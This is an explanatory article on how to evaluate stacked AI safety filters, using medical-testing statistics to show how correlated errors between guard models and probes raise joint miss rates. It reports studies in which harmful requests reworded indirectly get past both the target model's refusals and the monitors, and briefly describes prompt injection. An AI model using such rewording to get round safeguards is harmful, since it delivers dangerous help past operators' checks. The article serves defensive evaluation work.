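# Evaluating stacked safety classifiers: how dependence between filters determines combined performance

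## Safety filters, their errors and the case for stacking them

A safety filter is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and flags material the operator does not want the model to handle, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents often use several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the filters miss different requests or the same ones, which a filter's score on its own test does not measure. In what follows, the target model is the AI model behind the filters, the deployed filter is one already in use, and a candidate detector is a new one that an operator might add.

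### Kinds of filter

The most common kind of safety filter is the guard model, a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify text as safe or unsafe. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a Mozilla and Columbia University workshop, distinguishes input classifiers, which check a request before the target model receives it, from output classifiers, which check the answer before the user sees it. Because the user is waiting, a developer might run a small guard model such as the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard on live traffic and keep a larger, slower one for cleaning data offline. Some newer guard models read a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text breaks it.

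An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Probes require little extra computation because the target model computes its activations anyway. They are also fragile, as probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones.

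Pattern-matching rules are simpler than either. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied the checks that an operator places between an AI agent and the actions it proposes, such as deleting a production database. One check used no model, only a set of 174 regular expressions (search patterns for text) applied to the wording of each action. The others were general-purpose chat models acting as judges, which rated each action's risks and returned a verdict.

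The target model is itself a safety layer, since developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal has the same effect as a filter's block. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks to Google's Gemma-4-31B, eight times each. The model complied at least once on 60 of them, or 9.3%. Harm reaches the user only if the filter misses the request and the target model answers it, and Karne counts a leak only when both happen.

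### Scores, thresholds and errors

Guard models and probes can usually return a score that is higher when the text looks more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every case that scores above it. A fixed rule returns only a verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter flags, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate that came with it. Karne therefore set every filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the filters that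 guard Anthropic's Claude models, uses a stricter standard, calibrating its systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic.

The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% false-positive rate matters most when the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is low. Suppose a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct.

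Now suppose that 1 request in 10 is harmful. The same filter catches 9,000 of 10,000 harmful requests and flags 900 of 90,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. This share is called precision, and it can be much higher on a test set with many harmful cases than in ordinary traffic. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while holding recall at 90% would raise precision from 8% to about 47%. In practice, the stricter threshold would also lower recall somewhat.

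Recall and the false-positive rate do not have this problem, because recall is measured only on harmful cases and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Either can still shift when the kinds of cases it is measured on change.

### Ways of combining filters

An operator who stacks filters needs a rule for when they disagree. Under the OR rule, the stack blocks a case if any filter flags it. A harmful case then gets through only if every filter misses it, but one mistaken flag is enough to block a harmless case. Adding a filter can therefore lower the joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that every filter misses) and raise the false-positive rate, but it cannot raise the first or lower the second.

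Under the AND rule, the stack blocks a request only if every filter flags it. This prevents one filter's mistake from blocking a harmless request, but it lets a harmful request through if any filter misses it.

A cascade runs the filters in sequence, usually to save compute, and a later filter receives only the cases that an earlier one passes on. In the two-stage system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on the target model's activations, which takes little compute, determines which exchanges go on to a separate classifier, and the final prediction uses the average of the two raw scores. If the probe does not send a harmful exchange on, the second classifier cannot catch it. In that respect the arrangement resembles the AND rule, and the first stage needs a low threshold. A cascade can also follow the OR rule, with a first filter that blocks what it flags and passes everything else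 to the second. Which kind of error the second stage can correct therefore depends on which cases the first stage passes on.

### A deployed filter and two candidates

Suppose that an operator already runs filter A and can afford one more filter, to work beside it under the OR rule. There are two candidates, B and C. An evaluator has tested all three separately on the same harmful requests, with these invented but plausible results:

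| Filter | Role | Recall | Misses per 1,000 harmful requests | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deployed filter | 90% | 100 | 1% |
| B | Candidate detector | 80% | 200 | 1% |
| C | Candidate detector | 60% | 400 | 1% |

Filter B has much higher recall than filter C and the same false positive rate, but the operator can't tell from these figures which one to add to filter A. Filter A already catches 900 of every 1,000 harmful requests, so a second filter can improve recall only by catching some of the remaining 100. The table doesn't show how many of those 100 B or C would catch.

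### The multiplication argument

A common way to fill that gap is to multiply the filters' miss rates. Filter A misses 10% of harmful requests and B misses 20%. If B also misses 20% of the harmful requests that get past A, the two together miss 20% of 10%, or 2%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past A, B catches 80 of those, and 20 get through. The same calculation for C, which misses 40%, gives 4%. By this method, the candidate with the higher recall always gives the lower combined miss rate, because A's miss rate is a factor in both products.

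Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, state the claim in general form, as a product of the miss rates of all the layers, and apply it to a hypothetical insurance assistant. Their example concerns direct prompt injection, in which a user writes instructions meant to override the model's own. The target model refuses 60% of such attempts, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The shares that get past each layer are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and their product is 0.06, so 6% of the attempts succeed, compared with 40% against the model alone. The input classifier and output filter together also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

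The book states that these rates are assumptions, but its example includes a useful second case, in which the hostile instruction arrives inside a document that the assistant retrieves. The input classifier does not receive that document, so adding the classifier to the model's own refusals cuts the success rate only from 80% to 76%. Even if the filters err independently, the miss rates being multiplied therefore have to be those for the specific type of attack rather than averages over all attacks.

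Relying on several layers of protection is called defence in depth, an old principle in nuclear power and other hazardous industries. It is usually pictured as a row of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to a government-backed review of the research, use the same picture and say that AI developers are adopting the strategy. Most descriptions of the strategy contain no arithmetic, only the claim that if one safeguard fails, another may still succeed. That claim is true unless the safeguards always fail together.

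The multiplication argument makes a much stronger claim, since it puts a figure on the benefit. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the probabilities that an attack bypasses each of its layers, and then warns that layers which analyse the meaning of the text are likely to fail together. Yang describes the same reasoning behind the stacks that check agents' actions: a rule layer that misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a judge that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4%. (The prediction came out nearly right for that pair and far too low for pairs of judges.)

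Multiplying the two filters' miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the filters are conditionally independent, meaning that among harmful cases, one filter's verdict carries no information about the other's. In the worked example, B must catch 80% of the harmful requests that A misses, the same share it catches of harmful requests in general. Across all traffic, two competent filters will agree most of the time because both flag much of what is harmful and pass most of what is harmless. That agreement doesn't invalidate the calculation, but a dependence that remains among harmful requests alone does. The product rule for false positives requires the verdicts to be independent among harmless cases, and a pair of filters could meet one condition and fail the other.

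There is no general reason to expect either condition to hold. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered controls on generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and notes that layers may share training data, base models or infrastructure. Safety engineers make the same point about physical barriers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, applies the product rule only to barriers that fail independently under the conditions in question. It adds that having several barriers does not make them independent, and that building them differently helps but does not guarantee independence.

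*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains why stacking safety techniques might help and why it might not. It starts from the view that no single technique for making AI safe is dependable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic, and notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda have all appealed to defence in depth. It then compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the ten fail independently, the probability of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability stays at 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

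Real stacks presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but the gap between one in ten billion and one in ten is so large that the multiplied figure is of very little use without evidence about where. Dung and Mai examine which of seven conditions might cause each of seven alignment techniques to fail. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions are common to several techniques, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, contains no measurements, and covers ways of training and designing AI systems but not monitoring, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate how often two guard models miss the same request.

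The reasoning does apply to filters, however, and so does the advice that Dung and Mai draw from it. Research should often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of the others, even over one that fails less often on its own. So despite its 40% miss rate, C would be a better choice than B if it caught more of the 100 requests that A lets through.

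## Calculating what two filters catch together

To choose between B and C, an evaluator also needs to know how many of the harmful requests missed by A each one misses too. The arithmetic comes from medical and veterinary diagnosis, where combining two imperfect tests for the same disease poses the same problem. In that field, recall is called sensitivity, and specificity means one minus the false-positive rate. Much of the literature calls the OR rule parallel testing and the AND rule serial testing.

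### The table of verdicts on harmful requests

When two filters judge the same harmful requests, each request falls into one of four groups. Both filters catch it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates and m for the joint miss rate. The shares are then:

| | Second filter catches | Second filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First filter catches** | 1 − p₁ − p₂ + m | p₂ − m | 1 − p₁ |
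| **First filter misses** | p₁ − m | m | p₁ |
| **Total** | 1 − p₂ | p₂ | 1 |

The separate scores give the totals but not m. Given m, the other three cells follow by subtraction, so m is the only unknown in how the two filters combine on harmful requests.

To connect m with a correlation, give each filter a 1 for every request it misses and a 0 for every request it catches. The product of the two codes is 1 only when both filters miss, so the average product is m. If the errors were independent, m would equal p₁p₂, and the difference m − p₁p₂ is the covariance of the errors. A code that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the errors, φ (phi), and rearranging gives

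m = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the forecast from multiplying the filters' miss rates. The second term adjusts that forecast for dependence, raising it if the filters tend to miss the same requests (positive φ) and lowering it if each tends to catch what the other misses (negative φ).

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) writes out all four cells this way, using the covariance itself instead of φ, and credits the result to a 1985 paper by Vacek. The formulas add the covariance to the two cells where the tests agree and subtract it from the two where they disagree.

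### Limits on the joint miss rate

No cell of the table can be negative, and this restricts m. The two cells in which exactly one filter misses require m to be no larger than the smaller of the miss rates. The cell in which both filters catch the request requires m to be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Together,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ m ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The lower limit is above zero only for weak filters. If two filters each miss 60% of harmful requests, at least 20% of harmful requests must get past both. For A and B, which miss 10% and 20%, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. These limits are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives for any number of tests.

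The same limits apply to φ. Putting the upper limit into the formula, with p₁ as the smaller miss rate, gives the largest possible value:

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

The maximum possible φ equals 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. It is 0.67 for A and B, and 0.41 for A and C, whose miss rates are further apart. Two pairs with the same φ can therefore differ greatly in how many of A's misses the second filter catches. A misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests. At φ = 0.40, B would catch 32 of those 100, and C would catch about one.

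One remedy is to report the covariance as a percentage of its largest possible value. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test* (Elschner, Laroucau and colleagues, 2019) did this for tests of glanders, a bacterial disease of horses. On that scale, a φ of 0.40 is 60% of the maximum for A and B but 98% for A and C.

The lowest possible φ for A and B is −0.17, where B would catch every request that A misses. A negative correlation that looks small can therefore benefit the operator greatly.

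### B against C

Suppose that an evaluator runs all three filters on the same harmful requests and finds that φ is 0.40 for A and B, while C's errors are independent of A's. (These values are invented, like the recall figures.) For A and B the square root in the formula is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.068. Per 1,000 harmful requests:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
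|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 768 | 132 | 900 |
| **A misses** | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

For A and C the second term of the formula is zero, and the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04:

| | C catches | C misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| **A misses** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Under the OR rule, A and B together miss 6.8% of harmful requests, more than three times the 2% expected if their misses were independent. A and C together miss 4%. Adding B to A raises recall from 90% to 93.2%, while adding C raises it to 96%. C adds nearly twice as much as B, but an evaluator who multiplied the individual miss rates would have chosen B because C is much weaker on its own.

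B's 80% recall is still correct as an average over all harmful requests, but B catches 85% of the requests that A catches and 32% of those that A misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in medical testing, where positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among patients the first test flagged and less sensitive among those it missed.

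C doesn't have to be perfectly independent of A. It would remain the better choice until its own φ with A reached about 0.19. If C's φ with A were zero, B would be the better choice if its φ with A were below 0.17. The ranking therefore depends on correlations that many people would call weak.

How much harm a given φ does also depends on the deployed filter. Dividing m by p₁ gives the share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses, and subtracting this from 1 gives the second filter's residual recall:

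residual recall = (1 − p₂) − φ√(p₂(1 − p₂)) × √((1 − p₁)/p₁).

The last factor is 3 when the deployed filter has 90% recall and almost 10 when it has 99%. If A had 99% recall, a φ of only 0.10 would cut B's residual recall from 80% to 40%. A low correlation is therefore less reassuring when the deployed filter has very high recall.

Elschner and colleagues ran several blood tests for glanders on samples from 254 infected animals. The most sensitive, the complement fixation test, missed five infections. Three other tests had sensitivities of 96.8%, 95.3% and 92.5% on their own. Under the OR rule, pairing any of these three with the complement fixation test gave a combined sensitivity of 99.6%, because each caught four of the five infections that the complement fixation test missed. The differences in their individual sensitivities did not affect the combined result, but five missed infections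 are too few to show that the three are equally useful as second tests.

Two of the other tests had misses that overlapped much more. One missed 19 of the infected animals and the other missed 12. Multiplying their miss rates gives an expected 0.9 animals missed by both, but the actual number was six.

### Harmless requests and the AND rule

The same table works for harmless requests, with false flags in place of misses. If f₁ and f₂ are the false-positive rates, the share of harmless requests that both filters flag is f₁f₂ + φ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)). Here φ is the correlation between the two filters' flags on harmless requests, which may differ from the correlation on harmful requests.

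The false-positive rate of an OR stack is f₁ + f₂ minus the share of harmless requests that both filters flag. A and B each flag 100 of every 10,000 harmless requests. If these errors are independent, the filters have one false flag in common and the stack blocks 199 harmless requests. If φ is 0.40, they have about 41 in common and the stack blocks about 159. Positive dependence between the filters' errors on harmless requests therefore lowers an OR stack's false-positive rate, because when both filters wrongly flag the same request, the stack blocks one request instead of two.

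The AND rule reverses both effects. Positive dependence enlarges the group of harmful requests that both filters catch, which raises recall, but also the group of harmless requests that both flag, which raises the false-positive rate. For A and B:

| | Recall, OR rule | False-positive rate, OR rule | Recall, AND rule | False-positive rate, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent in both classes** | 98% | 1.99% | 72% | 0.01% |
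| **φ = 0.40 in both classes** | 93.2% | 1.59% | 76.8% | 0.41% |

The last column shows the largest relative change. An operator who required both filters to agree before blocking would expect one false block in 10,000 but get about 41.

*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the two harmful effects of dependence, lower sensitivity in parallel testing and lower specificity in serial testing, and illustrates the calculations with published data on infections in pigs and cattle. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) covers the effects in both classes under both rules.

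Fanshawe and colleagues also worked through a case in which patients with symptoms of bowel cancer took the same stool test twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers. If the second had the same sensitivity and erred independently, an OR rule would detect 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer and one more, so the combined sensitivity stayed at 90%. The miss rates were 10% and 20%, like those of A and B, and the φ of 0.67 between their misses was the highest those rates allow.

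Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, φ was 0.48, and the OR rule raised a false alarm for 13.6%, compared with the 18.9% expected under independence. The figure for cancers is very uncertain because there were only ten, and repeating one test is an extreme case of using two similar ones. Still, both forecasts were wrong in the direction that the formulas give for positive dependence.

These effects make the choice between B and C less clear than recall alone suggests. Suppose φ among harmless requests is also 0.40 for A and B and zero for A and C. In 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, adding C instead of B would catch about three more harmful requests and block about 396 more harmless ones. To compare B and C fairly, the evaluator would have to adjust the two stacks to the same false-positive rate.

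### Why overall agreement is the wrong measure

Two good filters tend to agree across all traffic even when they are conditionally independent, and the amount of agreement depends on the mix of requests. If they are independent in both classes, the covariance of their verdicts over all traffic is h(1 − h)(r₁ − f₁)(r₂ − f₂), where h is the base rate of harmful requests, r₁ and r₂ are the recalls, and f₁ and f₂ are the false-positive rates. This is positive whenever both filters flag harmful requests at a higher rate than harmless ones. For example, if A and C are independent in both classes, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.62 on a test set that is 10% harmful but 0.05 in traffic that is 0.1% harmful, even though each filter has the same recall and false-positive rate in both.

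Counts from the glanders study show this with real tests. Across all the animals, the complement fixation test and the Western blot, another antibody test, have a correlation of 0.77, but the correlation is 0.14 among infected animals and 0.03 among uninfected ones. The Western blot caught four of the five infections that the complement fixation test missed, though the overall correlation alone might make it seem redundant.

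A low overall correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that A and B are independent among harmless requests. If they are also independent among harmful requests, the correlation between their verdicts over all traffic is 0.066. If φ among harmful requests is instead 0.40, the joint miss rate rises from 2% to 6.8%, but the overall correlation rises only to 0.070 because harmful requests are so rare. An operator therefore can't use the filters' agreement in ordinary logs to estimate how many harmful requests both miss, and needs a set of requests known to be harmful.

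The stack's recall depends only on the table for harmful requests, and its false-positive rate depends only on the table for harmless ones, so evidence of independence in one class doesn't carry over to the other. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues, 2017) examined tests for a chronic gut infection in 1,197 sheep. In the statistical model that best fitted the results, two antibody tests depended on each other among infected animals. Among uninfected animals, both also depended on a third test, which detects bacterial DNA in dung. Mathevon and colleagues could not be certain which sheep were infected, so they inferred this pattern from the model instead of counting errors directly.

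Böttcher and colleagues appear to have found a similar difference in data on nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19. For each pair of tests, they divided the observed rate at which both were correct by the rate expected if the tests were independent. The average ratio was 1.42 among infected people and 0.99 among uninfected people. The 0.99 is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because if two tests each have 95% specificity, the ratio can't exceed 1.05 even if they share every false alarm.

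The first figure, by contrast, indicates strong dependence. For two tests that each detect 65% of infections, a ratio of 1.42 means that about 30% of infections escape both tests, compared with 12% if the tests were independent. A ratio based on joint catches can therefore make a large excess of joint misses look moderate, so it is better to count joint misses when evaluating an OR stack.

Dependence within a class often arises because some of its members are harder to detect than others. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of a severe parasitic infection, which is easier to find under a microscope and may also be easier to detect with a second test.

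### Three or more filters

With three filters, it isn't enough to check each pair. Take three filters, D, E and F, that each miss half of all harmful requests, and divide the requests into four groups of equal size. The table gives two ways in which the misses could fall:

| Share of harmful requests | Missed by, first arrangement | Missed by, second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | None | D, E and F |
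| 1/4 | D and E | D only |
| 1/4 | D and F | E only |
| 1/4 | E and F | F only |

In both arrangements, each filter misses half of the requests and any two filters jointly miss exactly a quarter, as independence requires. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that all three filters will miss 1/8 of the requests. In fact, no request is missed by all three in the first arrangement, while 1/4 are in the second. Testing D, E and F in pairs cannot distinguish the two arrangements.

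The general formula has a separate term for this. If c₁₂ is the covariance between the errors of the first and second filters, and likewise for the other pairs, the joint miss rate of three filters is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁c₂₃ + p₂c₁₃ + p₃c₁₂ + c₁₂₃.

Mathevon and colleagues use an expression of this form for the chance that three tests are all positive. The last term measures dependence among all three filters that the pairwise covariances don't capture. In the example those covariances are zero, and c₁₂₃ is −1/8 in the first arrangement and +1/8 in the second.

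The three-way term can matter in real data, though such a tidy pattern is unlikely in practice. In Elschner and colleagues' table of glanders test results, three tests other than the complement fixation test all missed the same three infected animals. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives an expected 0.03 animals missed by all three. Adding the pairwise covariances raises that only to about 0.5. Three animals are too few for a precise estimate, but the pairwise correction clearly left out most of the overlap here.

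An evaluator adding filters one at a time can avoid the three-way term by treating the existing stack as a single filter. For example, a stack of A and C under the OR rule misses 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The two-filter formula then applies to a third filter, with p₁ = 0.04 and φ measured between the third filter's errors and the stack's. The evaluator only needs to know how many of those 40 requests the third filter catches.

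### When only separate scores exist

Evaluators often have only the scores that different developers published separately. Clinicians have the same difficulty, because test manufacturers typically don't report how their test's errors relate to those of other tests. Böttcher and colleagues give two reasons why the medical literature so often assumes independence: this lack of data, and the simpler mathematics. Pokharel and colleagues, for example, forecast that a rapid COVID-19 test with 70% sensitivity and a laboratory test with 90% would together detect 97% of infections. Without the assumption of independence, these sensitivities imply only that the pair would detect between 90% and 100%.

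The recall of an OR stack must also lie between 90% and 100%, whether A is paired with B, C or any other candidate whose own recall is between 10% and 90%. The false-positive rate must lie between 1% and 2% for both A with B and A with C. Böttcher and colleagues note that these are the best possible limits when only the separate scores are available, so testing each filter alone on more requests would not narrow them. The limits also depend on both scores applying to the same kind of requests and to the thresholds the operator will use, which is often doubtful when the scores come from different publications.

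An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that φ isn't negative. Dendukuri and Joseph make this assumption for medical tests because positive dependence is more common in practice. The multiplied figure then becomes the best possible result instead of the expected one. Recall would be between 90% and 98% for A with B and between 90% and 96% for A with C, so the ranges still overlap almost completely.

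Fanshawe and colleagues recommend calculating the combined performance for several strengths of dependence within the possible range and checking how much the answer changes. For the two candidates, with dependence given as a share of the maximum covariance, the joint miss rates are:

| Share of maximum covariance with A | Joint miss rate, A and B | Joint miss rate, A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 4% |
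| 25% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 7% |
| 75% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If B and C depend on A to the same degree by this measure, B is at least as good as C in every row, so B's higher recall is a reason to favor it. To prefer C, an evaluator would need reason to believe that B's errors overlap with A's considerably more than C's do, and the filters' separate scores can't show that.

Sometimes the missing number can be calculated from other figures in a publication. If a developer reports that A catches 90% of a set of harmful requests, B catches 80% of the same set, and 93.2% are caught by at least one filter, then both miss the remaining 6.8%. The covariance is 0.068 − 0.02 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.12 gives a φ of 0.40.

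## Choosing the cases to test on

The recall figures for A, B and C, and the correlations between their errors, are averages over one set of 1,000 harmful requests. A different set could give different figures and might reverse the choice between B and C.

Most published recall figures come from benchmarks, which are public collections of requests that people have labelled as harmful. A benchmark score counts every catch equally, even if something else would have stopped the request. But A catches all but 32 of the 800 requests that B catches, and catching a request prevents no harm if the target model would have refused it.

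### Requests that the target model answers

Karne measured how much the target model's refusals affect the results. The study used 647 benchmark requests (193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT), each in three versions that ask for the same thing in blunt, direct or indirect wording. One version is the benchmark's own, and a language model wrote the other two. In a sample of 100, two human annotators judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% and 100% of cases.

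The target model, Gemma-4-31B, received every version eight times, and a request counted as answered if at least one response was harmful. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. For 297 of those 344, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer gave harmful help with the original request.

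Karne then ran seven filters, which the study calls monitors, on the same requests. Four were guard models and two were activation probes. The seventh, Latent Guard, scores a request by whether the target model's activations are closer to its average activations on 100 harmful prompts or on 100 harmless ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the results for indirect wording were:

| Monitor | Recall on 307 refused requests | Recall on 340 answered requests | Leaks among the 344 |
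|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

(The last column counts requests that got past the monitor in wording that Gemma answered.)

Every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The attention probe had the highest recall on refused requests and nearly the lowest on answered ones. It missed 55% of all the indirect requests. If its misses were independent of whether Gemma answered, it would have missed about 187 of the 340 answered requests, but it missed about 265.

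The choice of cases also changes which monitor looks best. With blunt wording, gpt-oss-safeguard ranked last of the seven, flagging 76% of the requests, while Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the attention probe each flagged 99%. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard leaked the fewest of the 344, and Llama Guard 3, which flagged 94% of the blunt requests, leaked almost all of the 344. Existing benchmarks would rarely reveal this difference, since only 14 of the 647 requests were indirect as originally written.

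Karne split the results into eight categories of harm to check whether the gap arose because Gemma answers milder requests and refuses more serious ones. Averaged over the four guard models, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, though for individual guards it was lower in 4 of 32 comparisons. The gap also remained at looser thresholds. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, the guard models missed more than a third of the 344 on average. Karne attributes the pattern to wording, which both the target model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm, and found that pairing monitors helped little.

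The requests that count also depend on the target model. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, that model answered 482 of the indirect requests instead of 340. The guard models take only the request as input, so their verdicts stayed the same, but the set of dangerous misses changed. An operator who replaces the target model therefore needs to find out which requests the new model answers.

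The study used only single-message requests in English. It dropped 29 requests, most of them biological, because the language model refused to reword them, so some of the most serious harms are missing. The figure of 153 leaks for gpt-oss-safeguard is also unstable. Karne gives 162 in a separate set of threshold tests, and 17% to 25% of that guard's verdicts changed from one run to the next.

Harmless test cases should be chosen just as carefully. With thresholds set on WildChat, Karne's monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. When Qwen3Guard's threshold was set to flag only 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, its leaks rose from 245 to 330. Both sets exclude conversations marked as toxic, which probably removes some of the harmless prompts that filters are most likely to flag by mistake.

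### Benchmarks, known misses and samples of traffic

An evaluator can adapt a benchmark by keeping only the requests that the deployed filter misses and the target model answers. This takes little compute, since eight responses to each of 647 requests is 5,176 responses, but few requests remain. If a deployed filter missed 10% of the 60 requests that Gemma answered in their original wording, six would be left to test a candidate on. More would be left if the filter tended to miss the same requests that the model answers, but the evaluator would still need a very large benchmark.

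The operator may already have a list of the deployed filter's misses, from user reports, incident reviews or red teams (people hired to attack the system). These are useful test cases because B or C would improve on the deployed filter by catching any of them. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, ran a test of this kind on labelled datasets. They added a small probe to each of three existing safety classifiers. The probe uses the classifier's activations to estimate whether its verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdict if so. Across two datasets, the probe caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

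That is a wide range for one method, and it depended on both the classifier and the data. The lowest figure was for WildGuard on data like its training data, where it had few errors to correct. Sandoval and Topcu also used a language model's judgements as the true labels. These mostly agreed with human labels, but some of the "misses" may have been labelling errors.

A list of misses from a live system is also incomplete, because it contains only the misses somebody found. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They note that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that the measured share correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. The problem is presumably worse for a chatbot,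 because someone who asked for help with a weapon and got it has no reason to report it. Misses from a red team may all come from the few methods the team tried.

Even an unrepresentative list can put an upper limit on the deployed filter's recall. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, derive the limit for content moderation. If a filter has correctly blocked T items and the operator has confirmed C misses, then

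recall ≤ T / (T + C).

Suppose A correctly blocks 900 harmful requests and the operator confirms 20 that got past it. A's recall can then be at most 900/920, or 97.8%. The true figure is 90%, so the limit is loose, but it holds however the 20 were found, because finding more misses could only lower the limit. It is valid only if the 20 are genuine misses and T includes every correct block. Agarwal and colleagues warn that platforms often remove content in several separate ways, and leaving one out of T would make the limit too low. Their work is theoretical and includes no test on real records.

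An evaluator who wants to estimate recall, and not only put a limit on it, needs cases that were not selected for being easy to notice. For this reason, the audit in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used two samples. It measured the precision of the social network's moderation service on a sample of posts the service had flagged. To measure recall, it used a random sample from the whole stream of posts, which could include harmful posts the service had let through.

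Random sampling requires a lot of labeling when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, A passes 10 harmful requests for every 98,901 harmless ones, so about 1 in 9,900 of the requests it passes is harmful. To collect 100 of A's misses, the evaluator would have to label about 990,000 of the requests A passes.

### What flagged traffic leaves out

Labeling only the cases that the filters flag is convenient, especially if reviewers already look at those cases. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting content by quality, reports that reviewers usually label the items the system sends them, but most of the items it passes automatically never get a label.

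In the worked example, A and B between them flag 932 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If reviewers label everything that either filter flags and nothing else, the evaluator gets these results:

| | All 1,000 harmful requests | The 932 that A or B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **A's recall** | 90% | 96.6% |
| **B's recall** | 80% | 85.8% |
| **Joint miss rate** | 6.8% | 0% |
| **φ between their misses** | 0.40 | −0.08 |

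The 68 requests that both filters miss have disappeared, so the stack seems perfect and the two filters seem to complement each other. This would happen with any set of filters, however many, because a harmful request that they all miss never gets a label. Counting blocks over time doesn't help either because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful content that a classifier passes doesn't change its block count.

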